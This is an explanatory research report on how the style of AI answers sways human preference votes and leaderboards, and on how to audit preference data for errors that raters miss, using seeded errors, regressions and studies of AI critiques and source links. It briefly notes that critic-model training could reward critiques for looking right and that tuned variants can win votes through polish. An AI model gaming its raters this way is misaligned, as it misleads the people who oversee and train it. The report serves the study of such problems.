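In April 2025, style control lowered the ranking of a model that Meta had tuned to win votes. Willison, in *Llama 4*, quotes Meta's announcement that an "experimental chat version" of its new model Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, as the site was then called. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, when style control was applied.

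The 110-point drop is hard to interpret on its own. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that only the differences between models' scores have meaning, because the site fixes one model's score and measures the others against it. The adjustment may have lowered rival models' scores too, so Maverick's fall of three places is a better guide.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

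If style control had removed the whole benefit of the customisation, the experimental version should have fallen much further than fifth. Voters may have rewarded features that the adjustment did not cover, such as the model's emojis and cheerful tone, or the model may have given better answers. The votes can't separate these explanations, because they don't record which answers were correct. The Decoder also notes that score differences between models are often marginal, so the gap between fifth and 32nd place may look larger than it is.

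Later in 2025, Arena extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. A language model rated the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. After this change, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes the latter result to requests such as "Roast me".

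Style control also can't stop a company from testing many versions and publishing the best result, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates. Arena now requires any model with a published pre-release score to be identical to the version its developer releases. But its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants privately, so a company can look for one that voters like for reasons that style control doesn't adjust for.

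### What the main leaderboard adjusts for now

Arena's main text leaderboard appears to adjust for length and formatting by default. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena also publishes versions of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards without style control.

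In May 2026, Arena added two corrections to these four leaderboards. They apply to votes from ordinary chats that Arena had turned into comparisons. One adjusts for voters' preference for the answer on the left. The other adjusts for the advantage a model has when it comes from the same company as the model that wrote earlier messages in the conversation.

Arena said in 2025 that it would soon add controls for tone and emojis to every category, but the changelog records no such change up to late October 2026. Those controls would still miss assertiveness, because an answer can be calm and neutral and still sound sure. The main ranking adjusts for length but not assertiveness, even though the evidence that assertiveness makes people report fewer errors is stronger than the evidence for length.

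In October 2026, Arena also launched an Alignment Index for AI agents, which measures failures such as false attribution and claiming that unfinished work is done. Measuring failures separately from preference is a more direct approach, but the index covers agents' work, not factual errors in ordinary chat.

### Equal length and equal waiting time

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction, then set the length term to zero.

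One check of the correction compared the baseline model's usual answers with those it gave when told to be concise or detailed. Before the correction, its win rate against its usual answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%, so most of the reward for asking the model to write more was gone.

The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Closer agreement with Arena doesn't show that the corrected ranking is more accurate, because Arena had not yet introduced style control, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features instead of factuality.

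Another of their tests shows that a length-corrected win rate is a prediction about answers the model never wrote. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only some that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A safeguard that limits the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

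Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose regression controls for differences in loading time as well as length and formatting. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally see a second answer from another model and choose between the two. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

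Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, from ninth to fifth. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that its regression may have left out the real cause.

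### When style carries substance

If longer answers are better, style control can remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues call their analysis "still observational" and warn that length may correlate with quality in ways they did not account for. For example, an answer that works through a reasoning question step by step may be both longer and better. The regression would then attribute to length some of the votes that the reasoning earned. They hoped to measure the effects of length and formatting with randomised trials. Arena similarly warns that positive tone may correlate with better answers.

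Scale's control for loading time may have treated some real quality as an effect of waiting. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason longer before it answers, fell from second to seventh when Scale controlled for loading time alone. Yet across the Claude models, versions with extended thinking beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so the extra time may have produced better answers.

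A randomised trial would show how formatting affects votes, but not whether a leaderboard should remove that effect. Some of the layouts described earlier helped students find faulty steps in maths solutions. Subtracting the effect of formatting would remove credit for this help as well as any credit for decoration.

Equal length is also ambiguous, because it could mean cutting the longer answer, which might remove a useful warning, or extending the shorter one, which might add padding. Dubois and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that anyone would want to compare models at equal length. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may care more about the uncorrected ranking, since they will read the answers with their formatting.

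A single coefficient also treats all voters as having the same taste. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.43 with a simpler Elo method. The researchers conclude that people's preferences differ greatly, but much of the disagreement could be noise, because users had submitted an average of only 59 different prompts to compare 20 models. The study also did not estimate each person's taste for length or formatting.

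### Errors in equally polished answers

Even with a perfect estimate of voters' taste, style control would miss part of the damage that hidden errors do. Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and that style is 0 for a plain answer and 1 for a polished one. In an invented example, voters choose according to

log-odds of choosing the correct answer = 1.2 + 0.4 × (style of correct − style of wrong) − 0.6 × (style of wrong).

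The 1.2 reflects how well voters choose between two plain answers, and the −0.6 is the drop in that ability when the error is in a polished answer. The 0.4 is their preference for polished answers, and the last column of the table removes the effect of that preference.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Voters choose the correct answer | With taste removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77% | 77% |
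| Polished | Polished | 65% | 65% |
| Polished | Plain | 83% | 77% |
| Plain | Polished | 55% | 65% |

When both answers are polished, voters choose correctly 12 percentage points less often than when both are plain. Style control doesn't correct this drop, because the style difference between the answers is zero in both cases. Removing voters' taste for polish helps when only the wrong answer is polished, but they still choose correctly only 65% of the time.

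A real leaderboard would not recover the 0.4 either, because it has no record of which answers are correct. If the four combinations are equally common, polished answers win 64% of comparisons with plain ones, and the regression estimates a style coefficient of 0.58. If polish hid no errors, polished answers would win 57% and the coefficient would be 0.29. Hidden errors can therefore double the coefficient, and an analyst would mistake the increase for a stronger preference for polish.

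The loss can also shrink a more accurate model's lead. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 70%, with independent errors, and that voters choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. The better model leads by about 37 Elo points if both write plainly, but only about 20 if both write polished answers, and style control doesn't correct for this. The problem would get worse if all developers adopted the same polished style, because there would be fewer style differences to adjust for.

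Style control can correct for misplaced trust if polish makes voters trust correct and wrong answers more by the same amount. When both answers are polished, the extra trust cancels out. When only one is polished, the extra trust affects votes the way a preference for its style would, and the regression can subtract it. But if polish makes voters worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, that effect does not cancel out, even when both answers are polished.

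To reveal this loss, researchers would need to label which answers are correct, rather than just add more style features to the regression. They would then add an interaction term, which lets the effect of correctness depend on style. In the example, this is the −0.6 term, which applies only when the wrong answer is polished. A negative coefficient would show that voters penalise errors less in polished answers, but only experiments with known errors could show whether voters missed the errors or forgave them.

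## How can a preference dataset be audited for missed errors?

Researchers can audit a preference dataset for missed errors by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) in some answers, writing each answer in two styles, and counting how many errors raters flag in each style. They can also ask experts to recheck answers that raters have already compared. Rechecking works on existing data, but it gives weaker evidence because a vote doesn't record which errors the rater noticed.

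### Four versions of each answer

To test whether a polished style hides errors, a team can write two correct answers to each question that make the same claims, one in a plain style and one in a polished style. It then copies both answers and changes the same detail in both copies, such as the year of a treaty, to the same wrong value. This gives each question four answers, a correct and a wrong one in each style.

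Each rater should see only one of the four versions of an answer, because anyone who saw two could find the error by comparing them. The team rotates the versions so that every rater sees all four kinds across different questions. It should also keep the original dataset's instructions, pay and time limits, since the aim is to learn what the original raters missed.

To record preferences too, the team shows each test answer beside an ordinary answer to the same question. Raters vote before marking any sentences they think are false, because looking for errors can change the vote. Raters who vote for the test answer without marking its seeded error probably missed it, while those who mark it preferred the answer despite the error.

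When an answer is wrong, some raters will mark a sentence that doesn't contain the error. The team should count this as a hit when calculating d' and c, because a mark on any sentence of a correct answer counts as a false alarm. But it should also report how often raters marked the sentence with the error, which is better evidence that they found it.

### Estimating d' and c with a regression

The four flag rates give a d' and c for each style, but calculating them from pooled flags ignores differences between raters and between questions. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, describe a regression that keeps each judgement separate. They wrote it for studies of lie detection, but it works equally well for errors:

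z(chance of a flag) = −c + d' × E.

E is 0.5 for a wrong answer and −0.5 for a correct one. The difference between the two cases is d', and their average is −c. To compare styles, the team adds S, which is 0 for plain answers and 1 for polished ones:

z(chance of a flag) = a + bE + sS + kES.

For plain answers, c is −a and d' is b. Polish changes c by −s and d' by k. In the invented experiment from the first section, k is about −0.5 if the confident style leaves false alarms at 20, and about zero if false alarms fall to 9. A negative k means the style has made raters worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

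Raters can also give graded answers. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses a signal detection model with three levels of certainty, which gives one d' and two thresholds.

The full regression lets each rater have their own threshold and sensitivity, and lets some questions arouse more suspicion than others. Ignoring these differences makes the results look too precise. Zloteanu and Vuorre illustrate this with simulated data based on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judged 40 videos. The average d' was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgements had been independent, the interval would have been only about −0.08 to 0.08.

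An audit with seeded errors has an advantage over the lie-detection experiment because each question appears with and without its error, so a question that always looks suspicious affects both sides of the comparison. Polish may hide some errors more than others, so the regression should allow the effects of error and style to vary by question. For the same reason, the team learns more from many questions than from many judgements of a few.

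### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose raters catch 60% of errors in plain answers, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in polished ones, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of wrong answers that raters must judge in each style is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 40% would take only about 95 judgements of wrong answers in each style. Showing that d' has fallen takes more judgements, because the false-alarm rates are also uncertain. If false alarms stay at 20% while hits fall from 60% to 50%, the team needs about 890 judgements of wrong answers and 890 of correct ones in each style. With 180 questions and 90 raters who each judge 40 answers, it would have 900 of each per style.

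These figures assume independent judgements. When raters or questions repeat, a common correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* calls the design effect. The number of judgements per rater is m, and ρ measures how alike one rater's judgements are. If each rater judges 20 wrong answers in a single style and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the required sample rises from 385 judgements to about 750.

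The correction for raters is smaller if each rater judges both styles, because a rater who flags a lot in one style will also flag a lot in the other. Repeated questions need a separate correction. The safest approach is to simulate many datasets with plausible differences between raters and between questions, run the planned regression on each simulated dataset, and count how often it detects the effect.

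### A worked example with source labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, ran a similarly structured experiment but varied the label on a text instead of its style. They paired each of 48 news articles with two reader comments, one sound and one containing a logical fallacy. For example, one fallacious comment argued that people should keep fearing snakes because tradition had kept them alive.

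The 505 American participants each saw 32 articles with one comment per article, and half of the comments were fallacious. The researchers made six sets of articles and paired the sets, so that an article with a sound comment in one set had a fallacious comment in the other. Each participant saw either the same source label throughout or no label, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. People with AI assistance had written all the comments, regardless of the label.

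| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The "human" label raised ratings of fallacious comments but not of sound ones, so it seems to have made people less able to tell the two apart, rather than just more trusting. The same comments appeared under every label, so their wording can't explain the difference. People in the two groups with mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully.

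The size of the effect is surprising, as is the similarity between people who saw no label and those who saw the AI label. Participants gave ratings instead of flagging errors, so the study doesn't provide hit and false-alarm rates.

### Keeping the facts fixed when the style changes

Rewriting an answer in another style may also change its claims, whereas researchers can change a label without touching the text. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, where they had language models add emotional wording to fallacious arguments. Raters judged about 91% of the 200 original arguments fallacious, but only about 86% of the 800 rewritten ones. Their score for naming the type of fallacy was 14.5% lower on the rewritten arguments. These seemed barely more convincing than the originals, so a preference test would probably have missed most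 of the effect.

In a check of 200 rewrites, only 89% preserved the original reasoning. If the other 11% no longer contained the same fallacy and raters got no credit for them, that alone would lower the score by about 11%. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because the researchers chose the models and methods that had preserved the reasoning best. The experiment also included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether raters became worse at spotting fallacies or just less willing to object in general.

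A partial remedy is to rewrite each text twice. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to find out which features reward models favour. To test it, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one such review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. This made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite had typing errors, so comparing the two gave the correct result, that the first letter made no difference.

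An audit team could rewrite a polished answer plainly, rewrite the plain version in a polished style, and show raters only the two rewrites. The rewrites are cheap, since producing two for each of 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

Double rewriting assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score equally in either style. Both assumptions are doubtful here. A model may drop a caveat when it makes an answer sound confident, but add one when it makes the answer sound cautious. A change in wording might also draw attention to an error in one style but not in the other. Double rewriting also doesn't help if the model corrects the seeded error while rewriting the answer.

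The team should therefore finish both rewrites and check that their claims match before adding the error to each. Within each style, the correct and wrong versions will then differ only by the error.

### When seeded errors go wrong

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows how faulty test answers can produce a convincing false result. In the study, language models wrote wrong answers in Turkish, and AI judges tried to pick the correct answer from each pair. One judge, GLM, was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 pairs and again with 500. When a different model wrote the wrong answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with the first model's writing.

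A programming mistake had cut the first model's answers to about two words. When Ballı read them, 81% were the start of a filler phrase such as "Of course", and 12% were identical to the correct answer. Once the wrong answers were complete, GLM chose correctly every time. The larger sample and the controlled comparison had made the false result more convincing because neither involved reading the answers.

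Simple edits are easier to check than answers written from scratch. Ballı changed the first number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged, and an automatic comparison with the originals found all 20. Such a comparison shows whether the text has changed, but someone still has to confirm that the new claim is false and believable.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers of each kind before calculating anything. If 30% are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty answer. But if 5% are faulty, there is about a 36% chance that reading 20 will reveal none. With 180 questions, the team can read every answer.

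Even well-made seeded errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for AI errors, warns that success on artificial errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), people judged just over half of the errors GPT-4 inserted to be convincing and realistic. If the rest are easier to spot than real ones, an audit that uses such errors will underestimate how many real errors raters miss.

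In *HalluPeer* (2026), a more encouraging study, a model trained only on artificial errors in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 real errors in a separate set, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. The test was small and used an automatic detector, and people may respond to artificial errors differently.

A team can avoid much of the problem by starting with real mistakes. *Mycelium* describes one dataset whose makers withheld the text a model needed to answer, so that it would make its own errors. An audit team could collect answers like these, correct the false detail, write the corrected answer in both styles, and then put the original mistake back into each version.

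Raters who find a mistake in every second answer may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. Mixing a few test answers into a normal batch would be more realistic, but collecting enough judgements would take longer.

### Rechecking existing votes

Experts can check the answers in a random sample of pairs from the dataset. The sample should include pairs on which the original raters agreed, because an error that every rater missed may not have caused any disagreement.

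Only pairs with one correct and one wrong answer are usable, because the others can't show whether raters chose correctly. The team should compare pairs in which both answers are plain with pairs in which both are polished, so that a preference for polish doesn't favor either answer. In the invented example about leaderboards, voters chose correctly in 77% of the plain pairs and 65% of the polished ones. Detecting that difference would take about 220 usable pairs in each style. If 15% of pairs are usable, experts would have to check almost 1,500 pairs per style.

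Such a difference would still not prove that polish makes raters miss errors, because the polished answers may concern harder questions, or raters may have noticed the errors and not minded. The team can measure misses by asking new raters from the same pool to flag errors in the answers. Comparing their flags with the expert labels gives a miss rate for each style, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

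Style can sway experts too, which may hide the effect the team is looking for. Suppose raters catch 40% of the errors in plain answers and 30% in polished ones, while experts find 95% and 75%, including every error the raters caught. The team knows only about the errors the experts found, so it would calculate that raters caught 40/95 = 42% in plain answers and 30/75 = 40% in polished ones. A real gap of 10 percentage points would appear to be only about 2.

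To reduce this risk, the team can give experts a plain list of each answer's claims and hide the raters' votes. It can also plant errors in the answers the experts check, to measure how many they miss in each style.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Raters who miss the same errors agree with each other, so the agreement rates that researchers often report as a sign of quality can be high even when raters miss most errors. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong. Two careless raters each catch 10% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, while two careful raters each catch 60% and wrongly flag 5%. If each rater judges independently, the careless pair agrees on 93% of answers and the careful pair on 83%.

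Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranks these pairs correctly, at about 0.03 and 0.36. But it can't detect errors that both raters miss. If two raters catch the same obvious 10% of errors and flag nothing else, their kappa is a perfect 1, although they miss 90% of the errors. An answer style that hides the same errors from all raters could have this effect.

Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that their labels are inaccurate. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that raters may disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their opinions really differ. They also don't accept agreement alone as sufficient evidence of quality.

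Their survey also shows that published studies often leave out what an auditor would need to know. They checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 details of how people had evaluated long AI-written texts. The median paper reported seven of them. Only about half gave the raters' instructions, 29% mentioned pay, and 22% described any step to ensure the quality of the ratings. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether raters had the time or the incentive to look anything up.

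None of the papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The median reported size was 170 items. Even with 170 wrong answers in each style, a study would be more likely to miss than to detect a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50%.

The survey's percentages are approximate. Mei and colleagues give their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another. They also counted only the precautions that authors reported, and some authors may have taken others. The papers come from academic conferences, so the survey doesn't show how carefully AI companies document the preference data they use for training.

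## Which changes to the rating task help raters find errors?

The strongest evidence is for giving raters sources they can check. Links to accurate sources have helped people reject more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, and quotations from web pages have made their judgements more accurate. Extra pay has made little difference. AI-written critiques help people find errors, but a wrong critique can lead them to misjudge an answer. Nobody seems to have tested how rewriting both answers in the same plain style affects human raters.

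### Checklists and marking the faulty passage

A checklist makes raters consider each kind of error separately, but adds a few questions per answer. Hosking's raters used one and still missed most factual errors, although their quality scores tracked the errors more closely when they checked for errors first. A checklist may therefore do more to make scores reflect the errors raters notice than to help raters notice them. Neither a checklist nor Wu and Aji's separate accuracy scores can give raters facts they don't know.

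Developers could also ask raters to mark the false sentence. This should discourage vague complaints, but it adds work each time a rater flags an error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online workers. The workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

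These workers rejected fewer wrong figures and also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was not reliable in a regression. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to object, without much effect on their ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones. Marking a sentence takes less effort than finding the right number, so it should discourage raters less from flagging errors. A developer could also balance the work by asking raters who find no error to mark the claim they checked most carefully.

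### Expertise, practice, time and pay

Beck's workers caught 82% of the errors involving wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Expertise should raise sensitivity to the second kind, but experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1 and a threshold (c) of about 0.7. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly objected to 29% of the correct assessments.

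The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment. If raters behave the same way, many errors they notice won't affect their votes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), AI critics caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced programmers did. The programmers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes to review each answer.

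Practice may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with access to web search. The workers judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when many had done the task before. Some of the gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Taking the majority view of about five raters per sentence raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%, at about five times the cost. These figures don't show separately how often raters caught errors and how often they wrongly flagged correct sentences.

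Giving raters more time may mainly make them more suspicious. Beck's slower workers missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures. They were somewhat more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted toward accuracy were wrong, so suspicion helped. The workers chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused the difference.

Paying raters for accuracy did not clearly change either their sensitivity or their suspicion. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to misses or false alarms. That bonus was small and hard to win. Jain and colleagues offered a more generous one, a full extra hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about, raters with the bonus were right 68.9% of the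 time and those without it 67.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters with the bonus also did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but the evidence that the bonus helped there is weak (p = 0.049).

### Source links and search results

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how source links affect how often people reject wrong answers ("hits" in the table) and correct ones ("false alarms"). They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from an AI that was right half the time. Some replies came with an explanation, three links, or both.

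| Reply included | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values of d' mean that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Links helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones and barely changed how readily they accepted answers overall, whereas explanations mainly made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong.

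The links added little time, about 11 seconds when the answer was correct and 30 when it was wrong. But 189 of the 308 people never opened one, and people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with links. These sources were real and mostly accurate. In the experiment by Łajewska and colleagues, where wrong answers came with invalid sources, adding a source did not help significantly.

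Quotations save raters from opening links. Jain and colleagues trained an AI fact-checker to search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict, then showed different parts of its output to different groups. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters' accuracy was 67.3% with no help, 68.7% with search results and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. Only the improvement with quotations was statistically significant (p = 0.023), and it would be smaller if the unassisted figure were 69.3%, as one caption in the paper gives it. In the later round, when raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped.

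Longer passages take more time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people spent about 2.5 minutes on each claim when they had passages from Wikipedia and one minute when they had ChatGPT's explanation. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but the explanations misled people when ChatGPT was wrong.

### AI-written critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They showed reviewers eight of its critiques for each summary. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted, and reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Reviewing took about as long either way.

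The critiques probably made reviewers better at recognising real flaws. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. If the critiques had only made reviewers readier to object, the valid share should have fallen more. The number of invalid objections still rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because reviewers made more objections overall. The critiques also raised the share of ordinary AI-written summaries that reviewers criticised from 54% to 78%, but the study doesn't show how many of the extra criticisms were fair.

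Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. They also tried it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down 6% of "flawless" answers.

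This comparison probably exaggerates how much reading a critique helps. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, and there was no answer key, so an invented flaw may have persuaded some reviewers. CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people working alone did, and people working with it fell in between. Critiques that made more claims identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones, so a developer has to choose how readily the critic should report a bug.

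Newer critics have the same trade-off. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up if a developer combined several critics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured them in papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. A rater without mathematical training would find these flags especially hard to check. Neither study tested whether the AI helped human reviewers.

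### When a wrong critique is convincing

A critique's style can hide mistakes, just as an answer's can. CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques, so training could have rewarded critiques for looking right. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by planting known bugs in much of the training code, which let contractors check whether a critique had found them. But they warn that critic models may introduce new, consistent biases into preference data, and they did not test whether data collected with critiques trains a better model.

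Jain's results show that a convincing but wrong AI assessment can mislead raters. When the AI had judged a difficult sentence correctly, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. When the AI had judged wrongly, the same information significantly lowered their accuracy, from 61.5% to an estimated 43%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. With only search results and quotations, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong.

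Showing raters the AI's arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm but brought no benefit, with accuracy at 64.9%, slightly below that of raters with no help. It also gave them twice as much to read. It worked better to show these raters what the AI had found and let them reach their own verdict.

A shared critique may also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A developer could test whether critiques mislead raters by attaching false critiques to some correct answers and counting how many of those answers raters reject.

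### Highlighting contradictions

People often overlook contradictions between an AI's answer and its explanation. In Kim's experiment, three of the AI's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures in its explanation put the share at about half. People rejected 30.3% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of the other wrong answers with explanations.

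Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested what happens when the software points out the conflict. They showed ten statements about visitors to an online shop to 90 people whose work was related to data analysis. Four of the statements were wrong. One said "over 2,000 times" where the true figure was 1,844, and another gave a percentage for customers of all ages as if it applied only to those aged 45 to 70.

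The participants, in three groups of 30, rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements. Another also saw the computer code behind them and its output. The third saw citations that laid out the steps and results of each calculation and showed wrong claims and the figures that contradicted them in red.

| Explanation | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Gap |
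|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citations with conflicts in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The citations lowered ratings of wrong statements significantly more than code did, and ratings of correct statements stayed high. This means raters got better at telling wrong statements from correct ones, since suspicion alone would have lowered both ratings.

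However, the red marks appeared on every wrong statement and never on a correct one, so participants could do well by following the colour. The experiment had no group that saw the calculations without the red marks. If raters follow the marks, they will detect errors as well as the checker that places them. A checker that marks 80% of errors and 10% of correct claims would give them a d' of about 2.1, and one that marks 50% of errors and 30% of correct claims would give them about 0.5.

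The approach also requires software that can recompute each claim, which is possible for statements about a dataset but not for most claims about history or medicine. Colour alone doesn't help. The highlights in *HoT*, which showed only where an answer used facts from the question, led students to miss more errors.

### Rewriting both answers in one plain style

A developer could have a language model rewrite both answers plainly before raters compare them. This would remove the advantage of an attractive style and might help raters notice errors. In the invented example from the first section, where raters caught 40% of errors, an attractive wrong answer won 36% of its comparisons with a plain correct one. Rewriting both plainly would lower that to 30%, or to 20% if the plain style also helped raters catch 60% of errors. If raters caught only 21%, the upper limit for Hosking's crowd, the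 wrong answer would still win about 40% of comparisons.

Tests of making answers more alike in style have so far used AI judges, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a language model rewrote two models' answers in the same humorous or attractive style before an AI judge compared them. One judge's measured bias towards its own answers fell from 8.4% to 5.9% with the humorous style and to 7.2% with the attractive one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) went further and instructed a model to make each pair identical except for the core of the answer.

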